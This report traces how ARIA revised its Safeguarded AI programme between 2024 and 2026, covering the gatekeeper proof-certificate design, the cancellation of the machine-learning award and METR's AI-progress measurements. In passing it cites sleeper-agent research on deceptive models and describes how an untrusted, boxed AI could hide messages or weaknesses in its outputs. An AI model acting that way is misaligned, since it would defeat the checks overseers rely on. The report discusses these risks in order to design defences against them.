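# How and why ARIA revised its Safeguarded AI programme, 2024–2026

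## What did the Safeguarded AI programme set out to build in 2024?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds outside teams to attempt ambitious science and engineering. ARIA launched it in 2024 to show that people can use powerful AI in settings such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. From November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm, expanded the software toolkit, moved the applications into cybersecurity, stopped counting on an international agreement around the programme's method, and changed director.

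The first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page credits him with five years of work on how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. His Open Agency Architecture of 2022 was an earlier version of the idea. Nora Ammann stepped down as director of PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation she had co-founded, to join him as Technical Specialist, and she succeeded him in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, became Scientific Director in August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he would advise on the whole programme, especially its machine learning and applications. Bengio was already looking for ways to gain high assurance that an AI system will not take harmful actions. He,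 Dalrymple and others had described a family of such methods in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

ARIA is a non-departmental public body that works at arm's length from ministers and is sponsored by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Each of its programmes has a founding document, called the programme thesis. Dalrymple published the thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024 and revised it later that year (together, "the 2024 thesis"). Ammann replaced it in May 2026 with *Safeguarded AI* ("the 2026 thesis"). In its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to the 2026 thesis.

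### Why Dalrymple thought testing was not enough

Most safety work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) left the models largely unchanged and tried to catch or reduce their bad behaviour. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, accepted that this work brought gradual benefits but argued that no one could rely on it. He examined two methods in particular.

In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model, take a random sample of its answers and estimate how often it does something unsafe. If the rate is low enough, the company releases the model. Dalrymple objected that although one unsafe answer shows there is a problem, finding none gives little evidence of what will happen when users phrase their requests in ways the testers never tried. Users can also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, a practice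 known as scaffolding, and there are even more ways to do this than there are possible questions.

In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke a model's worst behaviour, and the company releases the model if they fail. This is hard to scale because it takes close human attention, and even ingenious people cannot try everything. Dalrymple did not think the available techniques would be enough, even in combination. He cited January 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that the researchers had trained to deceive and that remained deceptive after later safety training.

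He wanted a guarantee of a different logical form:

*For every starting condition C in the family I, the probability that the system's behaviour becomes unsafe is at most p.*

The family I is infinite and is meant to contain all the plausible conditions in which the system might find itself. No list of tests can cover them all, but a proof can, just as a proof about all triangles does not require measuring any. In the launch statement, Dalrymple compared this kind of guarantee with the assurances that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

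This approach applies to fewer systems than evaluation does. A company can evaluate a chatbot that will answer anyone about anything, but it is hard to see how anyone could write down the family I for such a product, or define mathematically what would count as unsafe. Dalrymple therefore aimed at systems with one job in one setting. He proposed using frontier models to produce narrower systems that people could prove things about, rather than trying to prove that a frontier model is safe.

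### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple used the word "gatekeeper" for his safeguard, meaning both an AI whose job is to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits, and the whole workflow that leads from a frontier model to an approved system. Balancing an electricity grid, one of his examples, illustrates the intended workflow. An operator has to keep supply matched to demand from moment to moment by having power stations, batteries and large customers change what they produce or consume. Doing this for Britain cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement from an AI controller would be worth a lot, but a bad controller could black out a city.

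The work starts with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world in which the system will act. Its state space is the set of all situations the grid could be in, each described by the output of each generator, the load on each line and the charge in each battery. Its dynamics are the rules that relate the grid's state at one time to its state at another. Frontier models fine-tuned for the purpose would help engineers write this description. They might extract figures from spreadsheets and technical drawings, turn published papers into equations, or fit parts of the model to measurements. Each contribution would be a patch, a proposed change that people review before accepting it.

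The world model also has to represent uncertainty, and Dalrymple distinguished two kinds. If engineers have good statistics on how often a transformer fails, the model can assign a probability to failure. But they may have no basis for estimating how likely a new kind of customer is to behave in a certain way. In that case the model can only give a range, and a proof has to hold across the whole range.

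Next comes the specification, a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. It refers to the world model because safety in the physical sense is a fact about the world. One can state some useful properties of a neural network by looking at its inputs and outputs alone, for instance that a tiny change in a sensor reading never flips its decision. Whether anybody gets hurt is not a property of that kind. Dalrymple's sample specification, put into words, is this:

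*P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000*

Evaluating the formula means fixing one way all the unknowns could turn out, then running the world model twice, once with the controller acting and once with it idle. The case counts against the controller if a person is harmed in the first run but not in the second, so harm from a storm that would have cut the power anyway does not count. The result depends heavily on what the controller is compared with. A grid that nobody balances soon fails, so a comparison with doing nothing would excuse much of the harm that occurs under the controller. A sensible specification for a grid would use present operations as the comparison instead. People have to decide whether a specification is the right one, although software can check whether a controller meets it.

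The third ingredient is a proof that the controller meets the specification. Frontier models would search for it, and would have to hand over a proof certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes these certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Dalrymple listed many types. The barrier certificate gives a good idea of how they work. Suppose that the specification limits the chance of the grid's frequency leaving its safe range to 1 in 10,000. The certificate is then a formula that gives every state of the grid a risk score of zero or more, with three properties:

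- every permitted starting state scores at most 0.0001;
- every unsafe state scores at least 1;
- under the controller, the score never rises on average from one moment to the next.

If a quantity starts at 0.0001 and does not rise on average, the probability that it reaches 1 is at most 0.0001, which gives the bound. Finding such a formula for a large grid controlled by a neural network may be extremely hard, but checking that a given formula has the three properties is far easier.

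That difference would let people use an AI they do not trust. The certificate goes to a proof checker, a small program that people have formally verified, meaning they have proved mathematically that it does what it should. The checker rejects a wrong certificate whether the AI that wrote it was honest, careless or hostile. In his diagram of the workflow, Dalrymple therefore limited the AIs that help write the world model to roughly human level, because people must be able to follow and audit their work. He allowed the AIs that search for proofs and run the grid to be far beyond that level.

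Large neural networks are hard to analyse, so Dalrymple planned to make the controller by using a variant of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adapt a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify. When the verifier found conditions under which the controller broke its specification, such as two lines failing together on a cold, windless evening, those conditions would go back into the training as extra examples.

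A less demanding route was to pair the controller with a simple backup that reliably returns the grid to a stable state, rather than prove in advance that the controller always acts safely. Before each action, a fast verifier would check that the backup could still very probably stabilise the grid afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over at once, from a state the previous check had covered. The safety of the whole system then follows by induction, even if nobody understands the main controller.

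If the checker accepts the certificate, the operator may deploy the controller. If not, the controller stays out of the control room.

The weak point is the world model. The proof shows only that the controller is safe in the world as the model describes it. If a grid model leaves out an important type of failure, a correct proof doesn't establish that the real grid is safe. To address this, Dalrymple required teams of people to audit the models, which he called the "root of trust" for certification. He also wanted software to compare incoming data with the model during operation, so that operators would notice when the two no longer matched. He looked for applications where the science is settled and the difficulty comes mostly from the number of components, which is much truer of a power grid than of a national economy. Even so, no audit can prove that a model has left nothing out, so the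 strength of the guarantee depends on how good the auditors are.

### Three arms for three objections

Dalrymple conceded that most people thought guarantees of this sort were either impossible or too slow and expensive to be worth pursuing. He divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs) and gave each a sceptical claim to refute. Each claim after the first assumes that the previous one is false.

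Scaffolding (TA1, which ARIA now calls Tooling) was to produce software that lets people who are not mathematicians write and refine world models and specifications for the systems they know. This was meant to answer the sceptic's opening claim, that nobody can put real-world safety into a formal specification at all. The software had to work across fields so that, for example, a model of an epidemic could connect to a model of the electricity grid, since a lockdown changes demand. Existing modelling languages do not combine easily, and Dalrymple did not want to fix in advance a list of the kinds of things the world contains. His theory teams were to find a more general framework for expressing many such languages, from differential equations to probabilistic programs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their joint output was to be one dissertation-length definition of the languages for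 world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Software developers would then turn the theory into a version-controlled database that checks proofs, and into interfaces for setting goals, inspecting models and reviewing results. The first funding call, for theory, offered £3.5 million.

The Machine Learning arm (TA2) was meant to answer the objection that, even if a specification can be written, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. TA2 was to train a controller for some complex and important system, with a verified limit on the controller's probability of doing harm, that performed better than uncertified rivals and coped better when things went wrong. A demonstration in simulation would be enough. ARIA planned to give this work to a single organisation, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the award as £18 million.

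Applications (TA3) was meant to answer the last objection, that nobody would use such systems even if they existed because the economy would simply adopt mainstream AI, by having a real organisation deploy one. Dalrymple expected to fund many small, part-time projects first, to find out what customers needed and draft models by hand, and then two to four full teams. He asked for fields with settled science where unreliability was already keeping AI out, existing methods gave a standard of comparison, and better control could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He also wanted problems in sizes from nearly trivial to beyond what was then practical, so that teams could make progress early. His candidates included energy, telecommunications, supply chains and clinical trials.

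The tooling was to be open source, partly so that rival developers and states could eventually check certificates from one another's AI systems. The machine-learning organisation, by contrast, was to work under tight security, with non-disclosure agreements and a board to decide what it could release. Dalrymple expected the organisation's results to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for harmful ones.

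He hoped the programme would end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He thought success in any one arm would justify the programme, and success in all three would mark out a path to safe and transformative AI. His most ambitious hope was that rival developers would then agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards, and he gave a game-theoretic argument for this.

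### The revisions of 2024

Dalrymple changed the plan within months. He had invited public comment on the first version and consulted experts, and he presented the revisions as lessons from both. His reasons in 2024 did not include faster progress in AI, which ARIA later gave as its main reason for the changes of 2025 and 2026.

The order of work changed first. ARIA had originally planned to call for applications projects last. Critics worried that the tools might not be applicable, so Dalrymple moved that call to second, directly after the call for theory. Teams who knew a field could then tell the toolmakers what it required before the tools were finished.

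A further revision, Dalrymple's updated *Safeguarded AI* (2024), reorganised the machine learning work. It replaced four formal subareas with four objectives for the one organisation that would receive the award: helping people write world models, reasoning coherently about what those models imply, verifying safety, and training controllers together with their backups. The second objective, which was new, requires AI that can estimate conditional probabilities within a world model, such as how likely an overload is given that a particular line has failed. These probabilities are often infeasible to compute exactly, but a neural network may be able to approximate them.

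This addition loosened the standard of proof more than a year before ARIA cancelled any part of the programme. The earlier version had asked for sound upper bounds, meaning limits that the true probability certainly does not exceed. The revised one also admitted estimates that converge on the right answer at a known rate, and estimates tested against the worst case an adversarial search could find. Dalrymple wrote that it was uncertain whether AI could find full proofs for the properties he cared about, so he would also explore a weaker kind of certificate. This was a record of a randomised calculation whose method is provably right in the long run or probably close to right. A checker could confirm that the calculation had followed the rules and used properly random numbers, but not that the answer was exactly right. For the grid, such a certificate would support a well-founded estimate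 that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but would not prove it.

The same revision moved the sociotechnical work from Machine Learning to Tooling. This work covers who decides which risks are acceptable and whether a system may be deployed. Dalrymple wanted several academic groups to study these questions openly, which did not suit an arm with one secretive organisation. He planned to fund two to four social science teams. He also added a section on working with other countries through joint workshops, research visits and shared safety information.

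### Chronology, 2025 to December 2026

- 2 April 2025: ARIA called for proposals for the first phase of the machine-learning award, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025).
- 10 April 2025: Nine applications teams were at work or about to start, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
- 28 November 2025: ARIA announced that it had stopped the machine-learning award and would enlarge Tooling, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).
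- Early 2026: ARIA made cybersecurity the main focus of Applications and dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical projects (those in which software controls physical processes).
- By 30 April 2026: Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years, as ARIA (2026) reported, and became Technical Advisor.
- May 2026: Ammann published the 2026 thesis, which replaced the hope of timely international consensus with the aim of making society more resilient.
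- May 2026: The 2026 thesis also renumbered the arms: Tooling remained TA1, and Applications, formerly TA3, became TA2 in place of Machine Learning.
- By October 2026: ARIA was taking cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.
- By December 2026: ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in all, and moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

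## Why did ARIA cancel the £18 million machine-learning award?

ARIA cancelled the award because Dalrymple had come to believe that AI companies would soon produce, for their own reasons, many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for. He and ARIA's executives agreed to cancel it around the time applications closed in October 2025, and ARIA later moved the £18 million into Tooling.

ARIA had never planned to create its own frontier model. In its April 2025 call for proposals, it wrote that the gatekeeper would "primarily build on mainstream pre-trained frontier AI". The award would have paid one organisation to adapt such models in-house. Since the cancellation, the programme has relied on people using frontier models more or less as AI companies supply them.

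### What the award would have paid for

The winning organisation was to fork a frontier model, which means copying its trained parameters and developing the copy separately. It would then fine-tune several versions in parallel, training each further for a particular job, and combine them into a single workflow. To get the parameters, the organisation would have needed either an open-weight model, whose developer publishes them, or a deal with an AI company.

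ARIA set four technical objectives. They depended on one another, and ARIA told applicants not to tackle them separately or in sequence.

- World-modelling: the AI would help experts write world models that agreed with current science and predicted the effects of any relevant intervention, such as taking a power station offline.
- Coherent reasoning: for questions about a world model that are too hard to answer exactly, ARIA suggested two methods. In amortised inference, a team makes a large effort once, to train a neural network that can then give quick approximate answers to many questions about the model. Alternatively, the team keeps an exact search algorithm and has a neural network guess where it should look first.
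- Safety verification: software would check a proposed action or plan against the specification, either through a proof certificate or by estimating a bound on the probability of a violation and rejecting anything above a set threshold.
- Policy training: a policy is the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. The organisation would train one that did its job well and carried a safety guarantee for a limited period ahead, along with a backup that stayed safe in a wider variety of situations. ARIA was mainly interested in harm that the AI system itself would cause.

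Some of the AI involved would have been too dangerous to deploy directly. ARIA wanted the organisation to keep it "boxed", or isolated from the outside world, and to release only narrow solutions to particular tasks. In June 2025 ARIA compared the arrangement to a secure production facility. Each solution would come with a certificate that it was correct and unique, meaning that no other answer was acceptable. Otherwise, an untrustworthy AI could hide a message or a weakness in its choice among many correct answers.

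The machine-learning organisation also had work to do for the other arms. By May 2026 it was to approve the requirements for the software that Tooling's developers would write. The theorists were due to finish defining the modelling language in September 2026, and the developers would finish their work in August or September 2027. The machine-learning organisation would then take over maintenance of the code. Applications teams would supply the benchmarks for judging how well the machine learning worked in their fields.

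### A new institution as well as a research project

Because of the risk of misuse, ARIA put strict conditions on who could do the work.

The organisation had to be a UK-based non-profit. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could instead create an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what a university might help to set up. The organisation's board would have the sole mission of ensuring that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity at large.

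ARIA wanted secrecy to cover ideas as well as software. Its earlier notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, called for serious measures against leaks of model parameters and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. ARIA expected the organisation to keep most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets. Patents would have protected the inventions commercially but also made them public.

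Applicants also had to find other funders. In August 2024, ARIA only expected the organisation to have another source of money before the programme ended (*Request for EOI TA2*, 2024). By April 2025, it wanted applications to include evidence that others would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award, equal to 20% of ARIA's own grant.

Judging by the page limits, ARIA thought the main difficulty was organisational. It allowed applicants up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to explain, for example, how they would prevent a restructuring or a spin-off company from separating the inventions from the original mission, and how they would recruit a chief executive if they did not have one.

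### The two phases

ARIA split the selection in two so that more teams could prepare a thorough proposal and the large award would carry less risk. It planned the following timetable in its two 2025 calls.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens, with £1 million for up to five teams |
| 30 April | Phase 1 closes |
| 30 May | ARIA tells Phase 1 applicants the outcome |
| 25 June | Phase 2 opens, with a single grant of £18 million |
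| 1 October | Phase 2 closes |
| 17 November to December | ARIA interviews a shortlist and announces its choice |
| Early 2026 to end of 2027 | The winner does the research |

Phase 1 funded proposals, not research. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months, then submit what amounted to a Phase 2 application. Teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice to discuss their plans. Other teams could enter Phase 2 without taking part in Phase 1. ARIA accepted late Phase 1 proposals until 17 August, but offered successful late applicants a meeting and no funding.

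ARIA's own pages do not make clear who the Phase 1 teams were. When Phase 2 opened, ARIA wrote that it had funded "a handful" of them, and its funding page gives only the upper limit of five teams. ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 theory projects and no machine-learning team.

### How Dalrymple and ARIA decided to stop

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's 28 November 2025 interview with him. He had not realised that he could abandon the selection so close to the closing date. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would more likely than not choose nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him.

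In the Phase 1 call, ARIA warned that it would set a high bar for such a large award and might fund no team if it could not gain enough confidence in any of them. Dalrymple gave a different reason in November, saying that he now saw much less value in having any dedicated team because he expected many of the capabilities it would develop to "come online soon by default". The two reasons are connected, because the less he expected from the award, the stronger an applicant would have had to be to deserve it. Dalrymple did not say how many organisations had applied or what he thought of their proposals.

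ARIA gives its programme directors a good deal of freedom to change direction, and Dalrymple was grateful that he could stop the selection quickly and take longer to decide what would replace it. He already wanted a broader toolkit, but ARIA cancelled the award before he had worked out the new plan in detail. Ammann set out the full plan about six months later.

### Building or waiting

The choice was between building specialised AI for the gatekeeper and waiting for general models that could do the same work. Dalrymple stated his forecast and his conclusion but left some of the steps between them unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

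1. The award was worth whatever a dedicated team would add to the AI that would be available anyway.
2. Much of what the gatekeeper needs, including help with mathematical models and proofs, is also what AI companies are trying to improve.
3. General models will become good enough at these tasks while the programme can still make use of them.
4. The programme can use the models as supplied, without controlling how the companies train them.
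5. The £18 million would achieve more if ARIA spent it on Tooling.
6. ARIA should therefore cancel the award and expand Tooling.

Faster progress in AI, which Dalrymple said changed his mind, does not by itself establish the conclusion, because the dedicated team was going to start from a frontier model and would also have benefited from better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January 2026 a general model can find safety certificates for 30% of a set of grid problems, and that fine-tuning raises this to 60%. If a new general model reaches 60% a year later with no special training, a team still using its old version has lost its lead. But the team could fine-tune the new model, and if that raises the figure to 90%, the team is still adding 30 percentage points.

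The question is then whether the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as general models improve. It must eventually shrink on any task with a maximum score. If a general model can already solve 95% of the problems, a specialised version can solve at most another 5%. Fine-tuning might stay useful for much longer on open-ended tasks, where people can always move on to larger grids and more complicated failures.

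ARIA had asked applicants for evidence that would help show how much their work would add to general progress in AI. They had to propose a numerical measure for each of the four objectives and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. Then they had to predict how the scores would change over two years, both through their own work and through general improvements in AI. Dalrymple made no such comparison in his November account. He relied instead on a series of frontier models that had exceeded his expectations over the previous year. That is good evidence that general models were improving quickly, but only indirect evidence about how much a dedicated team would still have added.

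The timetable was a stronger reason to wait than Dalrymple's account suggests. The winner would have started in early 2026 and needed to set up an organisation, hire people and build a secure workplace. Tooling's software would not have been complete until August or September 2027, leaving three or four months to use the finished version before the programme ended. General models had well over a year to catch up before the whole workflow could have run as planned.

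#### What general models could supply

The argument is most convincing for world-modelling and proof search. Helping an expert write a world model mostly involves reading papers and documents, writing equations and writing code. Companies have a strong incentive to make their models good at these tasks because many customers will pay for them. Proof search suits AI training because a proof checker can grade any number of attempts automatically, so a company can train a model extensively without paying people to grade its work.

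Ammann's reading list for the 2026 thesis includes two systems of this kind: Google DeepMind's work on olympiad-level formal mathematics and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Researchers had trained both specifically for formal proof. Dalrymple's expectation that capabilities would arrive "by default" could therefore be met if somebody else paid for the specialised training, even if general chatbots didn't pick them up unaided.

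While it waited for new AI models, ARIA also hoped to influence them. Dalrymple thought that AI companies would want to use the open-source toolkit's proof tasks to train their next models. The companies would then do, at their own expense, some of the fine-tuning that ARIA had meant to pay for.

Coherent reasoning is a harder case. Nothing in an ordinary language model forces its probability estimates to agree with one another. It might put the chance of an overload on the grid at 2% and the chance of a storm and an overload happening together at 3%. Both estimates can't be right, because the first includes every overload that happens during a storm. In its April 2025 call, ARIA had asked for methods that would make reasoning reliably coherent, and contrasted them with "purely end-to-end approaches", which have no explicit constraint of this kind. More capable models will probably make fewer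 such errors, but that may not be enough for a safety guarantee.

Controllers raise a similar problem. Somebody has to train a grid controller against a model of that grid, and no AI company is likely to do that as a by-product of improving its chatbot. A good general model can write the training code and run the experiments, so a small applications team might manage what had once seemed to need a dedicated organisation, but someone still has to decide to do the work and pay for it. The lack of anyone to train controllers mattered less once ARIA moved Applications towards cybersecurity, where teams can verify software without training a controller. Dalrymple was already leaning that way in November 2025, when his favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

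#### Using a model that ARIA does not control

The best reason to think ARIA could rely on other people's models is the gatekeeper's design. The proof checker was always meant to handle certificates from an untrusted AI, so ARIA does not need to know what data a company trained its model on or whether the model has hidden goals.

This covers only proofs. For world models and specifications, Dalrymple's 2024 plan had depended on human auditors and on AIs of no more than roughly human level. The programme could choose to use a weaker model, but companies will not hold back their best models to suit ARIA's auditors, and people outside the programme will be tempted to use the strongest they can get. Ammann accepted in 2026 that how much AI can help people "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and listed this among the programme's open questions.

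#### What ARIA gave up

Without the dedicated organisation, ARIA lost its say over who could use the new capabilities. How much that matters depends on how soon companies were likely to offer similar ones. If the organisation had been well ahead of the companies, its board would have controlled something dangerous that nobody else had, and cancelling it would have been a serious loss for safety. If several companies were going to offer similar capabilities within a year or two, secrecy at one British non-profit would have achieved little. The risk of misuse would remain, but it would come from the companies' products, which would be subject to the companies' own rules.

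A facility that could box an untrustworthy AI, getting useful work out of it while releasing only results that people can check, would be valuable even if others were running the same AI elsewhere. Finding out how to run such a facility was part of what ARIA would have paid for. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann did not give that task to either of the two remaining arms.

Neither arm took over the job of showing that a certified AI controller can compete with uncertified alternatives, such as language models running in a loop. Verified software can show that proving software correct has become affordable, but it provides much less evidence about the cost of training an AI controller that provably keeps a physical system safe.

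ARIA also had to settle who would maintain the toolkit. Under the 2025 timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have inherited the code in its last months of ARIA funding and might have kept maintaining it after the programme ended, with support from its outside funders. In May 2026 Ammann was still working out how to provide for maintenance, documentation and a community of contributors.

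On balance, Dalrymple had good grounds for not spending £18 million on fine-tuning models to write proofs and help with world models. His case against funding work on coherent reasoning and controllers was weaker, and his only public reason for dropping the secure facility was that the team that would have worked there was becoming less valuable. A much smaller award could have paid one team to fine-tune each new frontier model and measure how much this helped.

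### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the whole sum to the Tooling arm. Ammann wrote that the aim was to broaden the arm's ambitions and speed up its work, and that Tooling was fully funded by May 2026. She gave no breakdown by project.

The transferred money was enough to double what ARIA had set aside for theory and software. ARIA's call for theory had offered £3.5 million, and its call for Tooling's software developers and interface designers had offered £14.2 million for three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Together these come to £17.7 million.

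Some of the cancelled arm's aims moved to Tooling, which now includes research on how people and AI systems can write world models and specifications together. That research had been part of the world-modelling objective. Tooling's developers also want the software to store and check certificates in the form of neural networks, for systems too complicated for anyone to write a certificate by hand. They expect AI agents to search for these certificates, using whatever models are available.

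The £22 million that ARIA has since committed to cybersecurity projects is separate and belongs to Applications.

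## How much faster was AI progress than the plan had assumed?

Nobody can say exactly how much faster progress was, because the 2024 thesis did not forecast when AI would reach particular abilities, and Dalrymple gave no numbers when he explained the change in November 2025. METR, the nonprofit whose measurements he cited, had by then recorded AI progress only somewhat faster than its earlier trend. The gap became much wider in 2026, after ARIA had made its decision.

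### What Dalrymple expected

The timelines in the 2024 thesis concern how long the world would need to keep superhuman AI inside safeguards before it would be safe to use freely. Dalrymple thought this would take about 10 years of research if the programme succeeded, and believed that people at the time assumed about 30.

The budget also implies a rough forecast of AI progress. Spending £18 million to adapt frontier models makes most sense if unadapted ones will still be noticeably worse at writing world models and proofs in 2026 and 2027, when the programme needs them.

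Dalrymple was more specific in *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, an interview the Future of Life Institute released on 9 January 2025. He expected a "critical period" in which AI would be too dangerous to put on the internet but still possible to contain. During this period, AI would be much smarter than the cleverest people, but not smarter than all of humanity working together at 100 times its normal speed. He guessed that crossing this range would take six or seven tenfold increases in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At one tenfold increase a year, which he considered a pessimistic assumption, the period would last six or seven years. He also said that "radical uncertainty" was appropriate for such predictions.

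That estimate gives the length of the period but not when it starts, so it is hard to check against later measurements. His timetable for the programme is more revealing. He hoped to have the theory worked out in a year and software that implemented it two years after that, and he expected a demonstration in around 2028. Ten months later he told ARIA that "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" meant the programme had to have an effect sooner. He said that both METR's results and the models themselves had exceeded expectations.

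Without a written numerical forecast from Dalrymple, an outsider can't tell whether he had expected slow progress or had expected fast progress that AI still exceeded. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With ten months of the year left, Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). People who followed the measurements closely were underestimating progress as well, so Dalrymple's surprise isn't a sign that he had been inattentive.

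### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The model usually works much faster than that.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It uses an estimate for tasks that have no reliable human time. Each AI model then gets the tools it needs and attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for cheating before METR calculates the result.

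The last step is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amount to this:

*P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here h is the 50% time horizon, so when t equals h, the probability of success is one half. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

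### The figures before and after the decision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original estimates, based on 170 tasks, alongside new estimates based on an enlarged set of 228. ARIA had only the original estimates when it cancelled the award.

| Model | When METR added it to its chart | Original tasks, minutes (confidence interval) | Enlarged tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | In the original series | 8.5 (4–16) | 3.6 |
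| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | Not re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 |

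METR had announced in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, so one can work out what that trend predicted for November. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed nine months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, then after nine months it should be:

*56 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 137 minutes*

The actual figure was 173 minutes, about a quarter above the prediction and well inside the margin of error. Growth from 56 to 173 minutes in nine months means a doubling time of about 5.5 months, which is faster than seven. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted its earlier suggestion that the pace might have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. At that pace, the figure would have reached 266 minutes by November, well above what the autumn models achieved.

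Three weeks after ARIA announced the cancellation, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Using its time horizon of 289 minutes in the same calculation shortens the doubling time from 5.5 months to 3.8. That one model can change the estimate this much is a good reason to rely on trends across many models, as Dalrymple said he did. METR's January 2026 revision also pointed to faster growth. With an enlarged set of tasks, the doubling time for models released since the start of 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

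Time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in 2026, and recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Extending the old seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2026 gives a time horizon of about seven and a half hours, less than a fifth of a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because METR had by then added much longer tasks to its collection, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the change of tasks alone.

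On these figures, the case for expecting rapid progress was reasonable when ARIA made its decision and became strong only afterwards.

### Epoch AI's index and MirrorCode

Ammann supported the 2026 thesis with two further pieces of evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore jointly estimates a capability score for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded results. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The index covers a wider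 range of abilities than METR's tasks, but a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular amount of human work.

MirrorCode, which Epoch published in April 2026, is easier to interpret. It tests whether AI systems can write a new program that does what an existing one does. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. Epoch estimated that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

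The two results are compatible. METR's figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time across a collection of tasks, and one success doesn't establish a success rate. Reimplementation also suits AI unusually well because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do, whereas an engineer building something new has to work that out first.

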